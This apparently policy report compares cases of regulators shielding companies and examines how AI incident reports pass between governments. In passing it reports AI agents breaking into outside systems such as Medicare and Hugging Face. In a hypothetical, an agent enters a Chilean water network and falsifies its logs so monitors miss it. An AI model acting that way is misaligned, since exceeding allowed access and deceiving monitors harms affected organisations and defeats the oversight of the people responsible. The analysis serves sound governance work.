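Regulators can also disagree about a risk. Before Canada let the MAX fly again, it required a procedure for switching off a false stall warning, which the FAA had not. Nicholas Robinson, Canada's director general of civil aviation, said this did not imply that the FAA's standard was inferior (House of Commons of Canada's *TRAN Committee Meeting* (2020)). A regulator shields a company when it withholds or softens what it believes about a danger in order to protect that company. The best evidence of shielding is a difference between what officials write in private and what they tell outsiders.

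| Case | What the home regulator knew | Who broke the silence |
|---|---|---|
| FAA and Boeing | Its analysts predicted more fatal crashes unless Boeing fixed MCAS | Foreign regulators grounded the aircraft first; the estimate came out in Congress |
| German motor authority and Volkswagen | Diesel cars polluted more on the road than in tests, but apparently not why | Researchers in the US, then American regulators |
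| BaFin and Wirecard | Journalists and whistleblowers alleged false accounting | Journalists and whistleblowers; the company then admitted that money was missing |

### The FAA between the two crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Eight days later, the FAA issued an emergency order reminding pilots how to respond if the aircraft's tail controls began pushing the nose down. It had already decided that Boeing would have to redesign MCAS.

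On 3 December the FAA's analysts estimated what would happen if pilots had the emergency order but Boeing never fixed the software. They assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly. Even so, they predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the MAX keep flying.

Most of the predicted crashes lay decades ahead, when the fleet would be much larger. Spreading 15 crashes evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years gives one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. The fleet had reached 387 aircraft by March 2019 and was growing by about 30 a month. At that rate, it would have averaged about 400 aircraft over the seven months before the expected fix, or roughly 230 aircraft-years. On the FAA's assumptions, the chance of another crash in that period was therefore about 2%.

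Officials could have honestly believed that 2% was acceptable, though it is a large risk for a full airliner. But the figure depends heavily on the assumption about pilots. If one pilot in ten had failed to respond correctly, the chance would have been about 21%. Boeing had a simulator result suggesting that pilots might respond too slowly, and apparently had not given it to the FAA.

In public, the FAA sounded more confident than its analysts. Its head of safety, Ali Bahrami, briefed two senior members of Congress on 14 February 2019, and the FAA described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off". This looks like an attempt to shield Boeing, but Bahrami later told investigators that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate. If so, the FAA also had a problem passing safety information up to its leaders. The agency refused to tell the House committee who had known about the estimate.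 Bahrami had spent four years at a trade association that represents Boeing before returning to the FAA in 2017, which shows close ties between the regulator and the industry but doesn't prove that he favoured Boeing.

Canadian officials knew that the FAA had made the estimate. Robinson testified that they had requested and reviewed its findings after the first crash. They asked for the full analysis only after the second crash, and the FAA then provided it. His colleague David Turnbull said that an authority checking another country's approval "will always be subject to the information we are provided". A member of parliament said in a question recorded by openparliament.ca that Canada and the FAA had signed a plan three weeks after the Lion Air crash to reduce or eliminate in-depth technical checks of each other's work, depending on the risk.

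Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. The next day the FAA told foreign regulators that it lacked the data to draw conclusions. By 12 March, China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and others had grounded the MAX. That evening the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, said that the agency's review had found no basis for grounding the aircraft and that no foreign authority had supplied data that would justify it.

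The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March after seeing refined satellite data and evidence from the crash site. Canada closed its airspace to the MAX the same day, also citing satellite data, so at least one other experienced regulator had waited for better evidence. An honest disagreement about those three days is therefore plausible. However, Elwell did not mention in his statement that his own analysts had predicted more crashes. If the FAA had sent that prediction to all foreign regulators in December, they could have weighed it for themselves.

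### Volkswagen and the German motor authority

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and turn on their full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the US limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Regulators call such software a "defeat device".

Researchers at West Virginia University, working with a non-governmental organisation, found suspicious emissions and alerted American regulators. The EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) investigated and demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen then admitted the deception (CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*). The EPA accused Volkswagen on 18 September 2015. Chancellor Angela Merkel said she learned of the cheating from media reports at that time (Gardner Web's *Merkel Denies German Government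 Role in VW Diesel Scandal*).

Germany's motor authority, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), had given Volkswagen the approvals it needed to sell cars across the EU. A European Parliament inquiry found that the European Commission and member states had known for more than a decade that diesel cars polluted much more on the road than in laboratories. But no member state's authority had suspected or searched for defeat devices, according to L24's *Car emissions*. So before September 2015, the KBA seems to have failed to look for the devices, rather than to have found them and concealed them. The European Parliament (2017) inquiry treated the member states' inaction as a breach of EU law.

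The evidence of shielding comes from what the KBA did afterwards. In a draft report in 2016, it wrote that the Porsche Macan, made by a Volkswagen subsidiary, had a "defeat device". After Porsche intervened, the KBA instead described the device as a change to the exhaust system's emissions performance. *Bild*, a German newspaper, reported the edit, and Clean Energy Wire's *Federal Motor Transport Authority sugarcoated investigation reports* (2017) adds that the transport ministry called such exchanges with manufacturers standard and necessary. It is sensible to let a company correct technical errors, but "defeat device" was a legal conclusion with serious consequences for Porsche, so the KBA should have explained publicly why it changed its mind.

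The ministry also took more than two months to publish poor results from its own diesel tests. It said it was checking whether the results were plausible. Firstpost's *German federal motor authority censored the dieselgate reports of domestic carmakers* attributes the delay in releasing information to pressure from the car industry. During the investigation, the KBA and a ministry committee met industry representatives 46 times, according to Clean Energy Wire's *This is how thoughtful the transport minister treats companies* (2018).

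Another German document shows how hard it can be to tell shielding from a legal disagreement. In November 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of using defeat devices in its 3.0-litre engines too. According to a file released to the Bundestag, the German parliament, German officials replied that the issue was peculiar to American law, because Europe didn't require separate certification of the exhaust-warming system and its presence was therefore not a violation. They added that they had not finished investigating. In July 2017 the transport minister ordered a recall of Porsche Cayennes with a 3.0-litre engine because their software behaved differently in the official test. The officials may have been sincere in 2015, but they took their position too early.

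The KBA did act against Volkswagen after the Americans exposed it. In October 2015 it ordered a recall of 2.4 million cars in Germany. It also sent other European authorities at least two notes about Volkswagen, the second of them Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt's *2. Mitteilung des KBA an die Europäischen Genehmigungsbehörden* (2015), so it was probably not trying to keep them uninformed.

### Wirecard and BaFin

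Wirecard was a German payments company and one of the 30 companies in the country's leading share index. In January 2019 the Financial Times began reporting allegations of false accounting at its Singapore office. BaFin, the German financial regulator, responded on 18 February by banning new short positions in Wirecard for two months. Short sellers borrow and sell shares, hoping to buy them back for less, so they profit when a company's problems become public. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against short sellers and two of the newspaper's journalists for suspected market manipulation.

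Wirecard announced on 22 June 2020 that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold was missing. Prosecutors dropped their investigation of the journalists that September. *The Wirecard scandal and the role of Bafin* (2022) examines the ban and the complaint.

BaFin had some reason to investigate possible manipulation, because Wirecard's share price had fallen sharply after critical articles, and traders might have known about the articles in advance. It also asked the separate body that examined company accounts to look at Wirecard's. But it put far more visible pressure on Wirecard's critics than on Wirecard. Foreign investors could reasonably have taken the short-selling ban as a sign that the German authorities trusted the company.

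The EU's securities authority, ESMA, later reviewed how the Germans had supervised Wirecard's accounts. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) lists several failures:

- BaFin told the finance ministry about the case often and in detail, sometimes before it acted. This created a "heightened risk" of political influence, though ESMA saw no concrete evidence of any.
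- Some staff who gathered information on market abuse had traded in Wirecard securities.
- BaFin's accounting team did not know about relevant press articles, even some that had caused Wirecard's shares to fall sharply.
- In some cases, confidentiality rules prevented BaFin and the accounts examiner from exchanging information efficiently.

BaFin therefore had plenty of warnings but probably didn't know that the money was missing. Some of its failures were failures to detect or escalate problems, and ESMA's findings don't establish that it deliberately hid a fraud.

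ESMA's review was also limited. Sven Giegold, then a member of the European Parliament, pointed out that it did not consider the short-selling ban or the charges against journalists (Giegold). ESMA had issued a favourable opinion on the ban in 2019, so reviewing the ban would have meant judging its own decision as well as BaFin's.

Germany has since abolished the two-body system and given BaFin responsibility for all supervision of company accounts. ESMA's follow-up found that BaFin had become more independent of companies and the government, according to IEU Monitoring (2024). ESMA still wanted BaFin to have greater independence from the government and stricter disclosure of employees' trades (Börsen-Zeitung's *Grounds for a gentle rebuke*).

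### Blocking statutes and American threats

Some democracies also restrict what companies can tell foreign authorities. France's blocking statute, passed in 1968 and expanded in 1980, bars companies from giving foreign officials economic, industrial or technical information if this could harm France's sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. It also bans providing such information as evidence for foreign proceedings, unless a treaty allows it. Individuals face up to six months in prison and an €18,000 fine.

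French authorities have rarely enforced the statute. In the best-known conviction, which France's highest court upheld in 2007, a lawyer was fined €10,000. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held that American courts could order French companies to produce evidence despite the ban. But since 2022 companies have had to refer foreign requests to a government office, which has a month to reply, and a cautious company may wait for its advice. If a French developer's agent had entered the Medicare portal and Australia had asked for the logs, that wait could have added a month to a delay like the 29 days OpenAI took to give notice.

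A home government can also threaten the foreign officials who regulate its companies. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. That December, the US trade representative named European companies, including the French AI developer Mistral, that might face fees or restrictions in retaliation for EU regulation. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed EU rules for online platforms.

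Those disputes mainly concerned taxes, competition and online content, and there is no proof that they stopped anyone from reporting an AI incident. But the EU's power to fine AI developers took effect about seven months after the visa bans. An official deciding whether to demand records from an American developer would have had to consider that the US government might retaliate against European exporters, or against the official personally.

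### Do governments go easier on their own companies?

Governments do not always protect their own country's leading companies. The United States prosecuted Boeing, and Germany fined Volkswagen €1 billion in 2018. German courts have also convicted former Volkswagen managers.

The size of the penalties for Volkswagen and Boeing still suggests some favouritism, but their crimes differed too much to establish how much nationality mattered. Volkswagen agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion in the United States in 2017, more than 11 times Boeing's criminal fine of $243.6 million, even though Boeing's deception concerned an aircraft whose crashes killed 346 people. However, Volkswagen had sold more than half a million rigged cars in America, and prosecutors calculated Boeing's fine from its savings on pilot training.

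Larger samples give mixed results. In *Too Big to Jail* (2014), the law professor Brandon Garrett found that foreign companies convicted in US federal courts paid much larger fines on average than American ones. This could reflect bias, or American prosecutors may pursue foreign companies only when the offence is serious enough to justify collecting evidence abroad, and such offences would bring larger fines anyway.

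*Is EU Merger Control Used for Protectionism?* (Bradford, Jackson and Zytnick, 2018) examined the European Commission's decisions on more than 5,000 mergers and found no evidence that it had systematically intervened more against foreign buyers. The Commission answers to 27 countries, so it may be less loyal to any one company than a national regulator is.

These studies also measure how governments treat companies, not whether those governments warn foreigners. The Justice Department charged Boeing almost two years after the second crash. A large fine may deter the next company, but it comes much too late to serve as a warning to other countries about a dangerous product.

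### Washington and its AI developers

The US government openly treats its AI developers as a national interest. On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force on advanced AI, and its founding memo calls for America's leadership in AI to be "safeguarded against compromise". The National Law Review (2026) lists six functions for the task force, none of which is informing foreign governments about incidents. They include organising investigations, setting enforcement priorities and helping to draft rules that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

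The FAA had a similar mixture of promotion and enforcement before 1996. An official who decides whether to investigate a leading American developer works for a department that is also meant to preserve the country's lead. But the memo also covers companies that break the law, so the task force could prosecute an American developer.

The task force has asked other parts of the department to notify it when they want to open an AI investigation and before they seek charges. It has no express power to block them. The law review article warns that notification could still slow cases and would give companies' lawyers another place to make their arguments.

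The White House has also worked privately with developers on safety measures. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes these measures as secret and reports that lawmakers criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". Secrecy is reasonable where publishing a safeguard could help attackers, but a foreign government that knows nothing about the measures can't tell whether they would protect its own systems.

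Emil Michael, the task force leader designing the US reporting system, has said he wants a framework that gives "the American people" confidence in the companies (Reuters). A system built for that purpose might give the US government excellent information while leaving other countries to depend on what that government chooses to share.

Australia's complaint about the Medicare break-in is an early test, but Washington's role is poorly documented. Albanese telephoned Altman directly, and the parliamentary inquiry questioned OpenAI's executives. The White House task force did tell developers that they must report such incidents. It did so 15 days after Albanese's announcement, but only one day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa forms.

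Disorganisation may explain the task force's delay better than indifference to Australia. When OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had used SEC and Census Bureau data, the task force had not yet adopted its charter, and it issued no such statement then either. The timing therefore does not show that Washington acted only once an American agency was affected.

Foreign governments can avoid depending on Washington by going to the companies themselves. In August 2026 the EU's AI Office sent requests to American developers. The AI Act lets the Commission demand information from any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Commission can fine companies that refuse or give incomplete or misleading answers.

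Direct requests work only if officials know what to ask for. The AI Office could have demanded records about the Hugging Face attack in August because the attack was public, but nobody outside OpenAI would have known to ask about Medicare. A broad request for records of all break-ins by a company's agents might have uncovered the Medicare incident, but it would also have given a small office many records to read, and Washington would have been more likely to object.

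The EU can make these demands partly because developers want to sell to its 450 million people. A small country could pass the same law, but a developer might withdraw its products, and the country would have much less to bargain with if the US threatened tariffs.

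## What happens to a report after it is filed

When a developer files an incident report with California's Office of Emergency Services, officials there may share it with other parts of the American government, but the law doesn't require them to. A foreign government whose systems were affected may therefore never learn of the incident, even if the developer obeyed the law and no official tried to hide anything.

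### Who else may see a report

California's SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity, according to the text on CounselStack. The law does not mention foreign governments or forbid sharing reports with them. A cautious state lawyer would probably treat the list of recipients as complete and leave foreign relations to the federal government.

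The reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so journalists and foreign officials can't use it to obtain them. The Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. An incident the office reviews in January 2027 may not appear in a yearly report until January 2028. A yearly report may also contain very little if only two or three developers had incidents that year, because details could identify them.

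New York's law is less restrictive about sharing reports. Reports there will go to a new office, which The Paypers (2026) identifies as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT). The office may send them to "other governmental entities". The bill text published by the New York State Senate doesn't define that phrase, and its ordinary meaning includes a foreign ministry. DIGIT may consider the risks to trade secrets and security, but it doesn't have to.

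In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests in the information they receive. They can still exchange information and issue warnings within the EU. They may give confidential information to a regulator outside the EU only if it is necessary and a confidentiality arrangement with that country guarantees adequate protection. Without such an arrangement, the AI Office could presumably send only a warning with the confidential details removed.

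The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that volunteer technical information about cyber threats, but doesn't require them to report anything. Shared information is exempt from open-records laws and keeps its trade-secret protection, and federal agencies may use it only for limited purposes, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). The act doesn't authorise companies to share with foreign powers. A developer that sends technical details directly to the Australian government doesn't break the act, but can't rely on its protection.

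The act has no express rule on whether federal agencies may pass the information abroad, but in practice they share such material. After Chinese state hackers known as Salt Typhoon broke into American telecoms networks, companies and agencies worked together on the response, and information about the attacks reached 80 other countries. The law firm Wiley Rein gives the act some of the credit in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026).

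| Law | May officials pass a report to a foreign government? |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Unaddressed |
| New York RAISE Act | Apparently allowed, at DIGIT's discretion |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Allowed if a confidentiality arrangement exists; otherwise barred for confidential information |
| US information-sharing act of 2015 | Unaddressed, though agencies share such information in practice |

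None of the four requires officials to warn a foreign government.

The 2015 act is due to expire on 11 December 2026. It has lapsed twice since September 2025, and Congress has renewed it only for short periods. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has held up a long-term renewal over free speech concerns (Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026)). Companies could still share information during another lapse, but their lawyers would have more reason to tell them to wait. Congress made its February 2026 renewal retroactive, which restored legal protection but could not make up for warnings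 that companies had held back.

### The case for confidentiality

Companies and their employees write more candidly when they don't expect their words to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Pilots' reports to NASA work partly for this reason. A full incident report may also describe how a developer trains and monitors its models, which rivals would like to know.

Publication could help attackers too. A report explaining how an agent got past a monitor also shows others how to get past it, and other developers may use similar monitors. The report may also reveal an unfixed weakness in the victim's systems.

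However, these are mainly reasons to keep a report from the public. The affected government needs to know when the agent entered, how it got in, which systems it reached and what it took, but seldom how the developer built the model. An official could therefore remove most of the trade secrets and still send a useful warning.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients, just as it grows with the number of a company's employees who know. That supports telling fewer governments, but it's a weak reason not to tell the one whose systems the agent entered.

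Two objections are stronger. First, New York can exempt a report from its own freedom of information law, but it can't stop a foreign parliament from publishing it. Australia's government, for example, tabled its emails about the Medicare break-in in parliament at a senator's request. Second, the affected government may be a rival. If an agent entered a Chinese network through a flaw in widely used software, a full warning would reveal the flaw to China's security services, which could use it elsewhere. American officials might reasonably wait for a repair before sharing the technical details, though they could still say that an intrusion had happened.

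Secrecy also makes it hard to check what the authority itself does with reports. When the EPA stopped publishing chemical companies' reports, outsiders could see that no new ones were appearing. In California, by contrast, they would see one anonymised report a year whether officials had acted on every incident or on none.

### When states must warn each other

Governments have agreed to warn each other about some other dangers. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, Swedish monitoring stations detected the radiation before the Soviet Union publicly acknowledged the accident, which took it almost three days. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September. The table compares the convention with the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, and with articles on preventing transboundary harm that the International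 Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001.

| Instrument | What triggers a warning | What the state must do | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear convention, Articles 1 and 2 | An actual or possible cross-border release "that could be of radiological safety significance for another State" | "Forthwith notify" the states that are or may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency | Yes, on its parties |
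| Health regulations, Article 6 | "All events which may constitute a public health emergency of international concern" | Notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing the event | Yes, on their parties |
| 2001 articles, Article 17 | An emergency involving an activity that risks significant transboundary harm "through their physical consequences" | Notify the state likely to be affected "without delay and by the most expeditious means" | Not as a treaty, though parts reflect customary law |

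Under the health regulations, states must notify the WHO of any event that meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread internationally, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. For a few diseases, such as smallpox, a single case is enough. An AI treaty could use a similar test, which would leave less room for argument than the phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" in the American state laws.

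An AI incident could already trigger one of these duties, but perhaps not for the developer's home country. If an American AI agent damaged a reactor in France and radiation threatened Belgium, France would have to warn Belgium. The nuclear convention would not require the United States to do so, because the reactor wasn't American. The health regulations likewise cover events within a state's own territory, so the first duty would fall on the country with the outbreak, even if someone abroad had used an American model to design the pathogen.

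The 2001 articles come closer, because they apply to hazardous activities in the state of origin, including private ones. But they cover only physical consequences, so they might apply to an agent that shut down another country's power grid, but almost certainly not to the Medicare break-in. They also let a state withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, as long as it cooperates in good faith and provides as much as it can.

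Nuclear and health authorities can learn of an incident without relying on the state responsible. Radiation crosses borders, where other countries can measure it. The WHO can act on unofficial reports of an outbreak by asking the government concerned to verify them, and the government must give an initial reply within 24 hours. No international body has a comparable power over AI incidents, and other countries can't detect the contents of a developer's logs from abroad.

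### What a state owes if its company hid the event

A state isn't normally responsible under international law for what a private company does. If OpenAI had hidden the Medicare break-in, Australia would have had to show that the United States breached a duty of its own, which would have depended on what American officials knew or should have known.

The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain couldn't prove who had laid the mines. The court still held Albania responsible, because Albania must have known about the mines and had warned nobody.

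The court's reasoning went in steps:

1. A state doesn't necessarily know about everything that happens on its territory, so Albania's control of the waters didn't prove that it knew about the mines.
2. That control did make it hard for Britain to get direct evidence, so the court allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence.
3. The circumstantial evidence had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.
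4. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and naval experts found that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying the mines. The court concluded that Albania knew.
5. Albania therefore had a duty to tell ships about the danger, because a state must not "knowingly" allow others to use its territory to violate another state's rights.

A government could rarely observe an AI incident for itself. An agent running in a data centre in Texas looks much the same from outside whether it is solving a puzzle or breaking into an Australian ministry's network. Without a report, an alert or a government official at the company, a court couldn't readily infer that the US government knew about the break-in. If the break-in did no damage, Australia would also have to show that it violated Australia's rights, and states disagree about whether such intrusions violate a state's rights.

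The court has since developed a second argument, due diligence, under which a state must make reasonable efforts to prevent harm from its territory. In its 2010 *Pulp Mills* judgment, about pollution of a river between Uruguay and Argentina, it said this duty requires suitable rules and "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement". In a 2007 case about genocide in Bosnia, it held that the duty to prevent genocide arises when a state learns of a serious risk or should normally have learned of it.

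If the same standard applied to AI, a government couldn't excuse its ignorance by saying it never asked. Before July 2026, American officials might fairly have said that they didn't expect test agents to break into other people's systems, but the Hugging Face attack made that excuse much weaker. A government that knew of the attack and still didn't ask its other developers about similar events could be accused of ignoring something it should have known.

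But the United States doesn't accept that due diligence is a general legal duty in cyberspace. It told the United Nations in 2021 that it had not found the state practice needed to support one. Many other governments disagree. Australia would also struggle to get a ruling, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s. Australia would need American consent or a treaty that let the court hear the dispute.

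Under *Corfu Channel*, a government that learns about dangers from required reports may have to warn others. That rule alone gives it a reason not to monitor its developers, much as fines for concealment can give a developer a reason not to search its logs. A duty of due diligence is meant to remove the advantage of not knowing, but it will put little pressure on governments that do not accept it.

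International law treats the acts of a country's regional authorities as acts of the country, so a national government can't necessarily avoid knowledge of an incident by leaving reports with a regional agency. A report filed with a California agency could arguably count as knowledge held by the United States, even if no federal official had read it.

### The channels that exist for AI

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026; *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, Xinhua, 2026). In a speech on 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it as a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times,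 2026). A week later, public statements still didn't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Neither statement specifies which incidents each country must report to the other.

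Analysts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagree about what the threshold might be. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the Medicare one would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

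Triolo's threshold would give more useful warnings, because an agent's first intrusions may do no damage. It would also produce many more alerts. OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations by October. If a tenth of those cases had involved the other country, officials would have had at least ten alerts from one company to examine. Chan's version would be easier to run, but the alert would arrive only after the hospital had shut.

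Triolo also said that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Neither has a complete one, since the American state laws and probably China's four-hour rule would not cover a break-in like the Medicare one. Until that changes, either government could honestly answer that it had nothing to report.

Two broader arrangements have even less to do with urgent warnings. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a voluntary common framework for reporting AI incidents. It has 29 criteria, such as the date, the type of harm and the system involved, so that governments can compare reports. The OECD also runs a scheme in which companies report how they manage AI risks, but joining it doesn't oblige them to report incidents.

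An international network of AI safety institutes, launched in 2024, connects government bodies that test advanced models. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and Australia, and it focuses on the science of testing. A member may warn another about an incident, and would save time by already knowing whom to call, but membership does not legally require a warning. Australia's institute learned of the Medicare break-in from its own government.

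| Channel | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|
| US-China incident channel | A political commitment to set it up; no public threshold or deadline for sending an alert |
| OECD incident framework | Nothing; governments may use its format |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nothing about incidents; members cooperate voluntarily |

### One report filed in California

Suppose that in February 2027 an AI agent run by a Californian developer enters the network of a water company in Chile while working on an internal task. It falsifies its activity logs so that the developer's monitors miss the intrusion. The water supply is unaffected. On 1 March the developer's analysts conclude that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, which makes the event a critical safety incident. The developer files a report in California on 16 March, the last day allowed.

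The report may not mention Chile. California's form must include fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The event is reportable because of the falsified logs, so a developer could describe them accurately and leave out the water company. An official who read the report would then not know there was a foreign government to warn.

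If the report does mention Chile, the news could reach the Chilean government in several lawful ways:

| Route | Legal position | Where it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tells Chile's government | Generally allowed, but not required | The developer decides against it or writes to an inbox nobody reads promptly |
| The developer tells the water company, which tells the government | Generally allowed; Chilean law requires essential services to report significant cyber incidents | The developer doesn't tell the company, or the company decides the intrusion wasn't significant |
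| California tells Washington, which tells Chile | Allowed at the first step and usually at the second | Either government keeps the report |
| California tells Chile | Unaddressed | State lawyers advise against it |
| New York tells Chile | Apparently allowed | DIGIT decides not to, or reads "governmental entities" as American ones |
| The EU's AI Office tells Chile | Allowed for confidential details only under a suitable arrangement | The developer has no duty to report to the EU, or Chile has no such arrangement |
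| Chile reads California's yearly report | Allowed if the report is public | The report is anonymised and may appear ten months later |

The route through Washington probably has the best contacts in Chile. The United States and Chile are both parties to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which lets one country send another information from its own criminal investigations without waiting for a request. The convention does not require this, so an American prosecutor could withhold the information to protect an investigation.

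This route could also be slow. If California took a week to forward the report and a federal agency took two more weeks to check it and clear it for release, Chile would hear on 6 April, 36 days after the analysts reached their conclusion. California's deadline covers only the first 15 of those days. Unlike China's incident rules, SB 53 sets no deadline for forwarding a report.

Several routes together are more reliable than any one. In a made-up example, if California has a 70% chance of forwarding the report and Washington then has a 50% chance of telling Chile, that route succeeds 35% of the time. If the developer also has a 50% chance of telling Chile directly, New York has a 30% chance of doing so, and the three routes are independent, Chile hears from at least one of them about 77% of the time. The routes wouldn't be independent in practice, because a mild description from the developer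 would make both California and New York less likely to act.

The developer would have to warn an authority directly only if the states' 24-hour rule applied, for example because the agent was preparing to change the chemicals in the water. That authority might be Chilean. If the water company were in Shanghai, American officials could also use the new incident channel, once someone was staffing it.

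If the developer had not filed a report, Chile would have depended on the developer's goodwill, a leak, or the water company noticing the intrusion itself, as Hugging Face did.

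## Reporting rules that make concealment harder

Governments can't pass on a report that a developer never wrote. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper by an AI governance think tank, argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents, that outsiders investigate them, or that the rest of the industry learns from them. The public heard about the recent cases from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies their agents had broken into, and government evaluators. Mandatory reports are missing from that list, although several jurisdictions already required them. (Some developers may have filed reports that officials kept confidential.)

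GovAI's main example is the Hugging Face attack, which California officials said fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. The voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons, but their narrow scope left important questions unanswered. According to Hoefer, GovAI recommends extending reporting rules to near misses and encouraging early, candid reports.

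The US government has so far offered voluntary guidance. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for developers that train and test AI agents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. Ignoring them might therefore count against a company in a lawsuit, even though no agency can fine it for doing so.

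### A deadline that starts at reasonable belief

OpenAI delayed telling Australia about the Medicare break-in partly because it wanted to finish investigating. A deadline that starts when staff reasonably believe an incident has happened removes that excuse, provided the company can send the basic facts first and correct them later.

In September 2026 OpenAI set itself a disclosure timetable of six or twelve business days. The table applies several deadlines to the Medicare case, assuming each would have started on 12 August, by which time OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in.

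| Deadline | Latest date for telling Australia |
|---|---|
| 72 hours | 15 August |
| Six business days | 20 August |
| Twelve business days | 28 August |
| What OpenAI did | 10 September |

The news would have come almost two weeks earlier even under the longer of OpenAI's own deadlines. But a company can change a voluntary timetable whenever it becomes inconvenient.

The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the US House introduced in July 2026, would give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in an earlier proposal, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Three of the bill's four triggers for reporting don't require any harm to have occurred.

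*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests varying the deadline with severity, from 24 hours for the worst incidents to 15 days for the mildest. Officials would get fewer hurried reports about trivial events, but a company could gain two weeks by rating an incident as mild. Services Australia itself rated the Medicare break-in "low".

A company can also get around a reasonable-belief test by keeping beliefs out of its records. Managers might tell analysts to record only raw observations and leave the conclusions to lawyers. The National Law Review notes that the federal practices do not address legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court, and advises companies to consider running investigations under a lawyer's direction. Privilege generally doesn't protect the underlying facts, so a rule is harder to evade if the deadline runs from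 a specific event listed in the rule. It is harder to dispute that "an agent sent commands to a computer outside its permitted list" than that "a critical safety incident occurred".

### Near misses and the risk of a flood

Developers seldom have to report near misses, which are also the easiest events to hide. Most definitions of an AI incident written for policymakers, including those of the OECD and the EU's AI Act, require actual harm, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). Officials who rely on these definitions may not learn that a safeguard is failing until it fails completely.

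Other industries report problems before they cause harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites international aviation rules, which require investigations of near misses under a no-blame principle, and the Basel II banking rules, which treat near-miss data as part of risk management. *Deviant Machines* argues that AI regulators likewise need a count of the cases of misbehaviour that developers contained, as well as of the failures. Otherwise, regulators see only the cases that developers choose to publish.

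The main objection is that minor reports will bury the serious ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says voluntary channels are generally better for near misses and that overly broad mandatory triggers could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. The objection deserves to be taken seriously, because GM had reported 2,004 death and injury claims and the US regulator still did not find the faulty switch.

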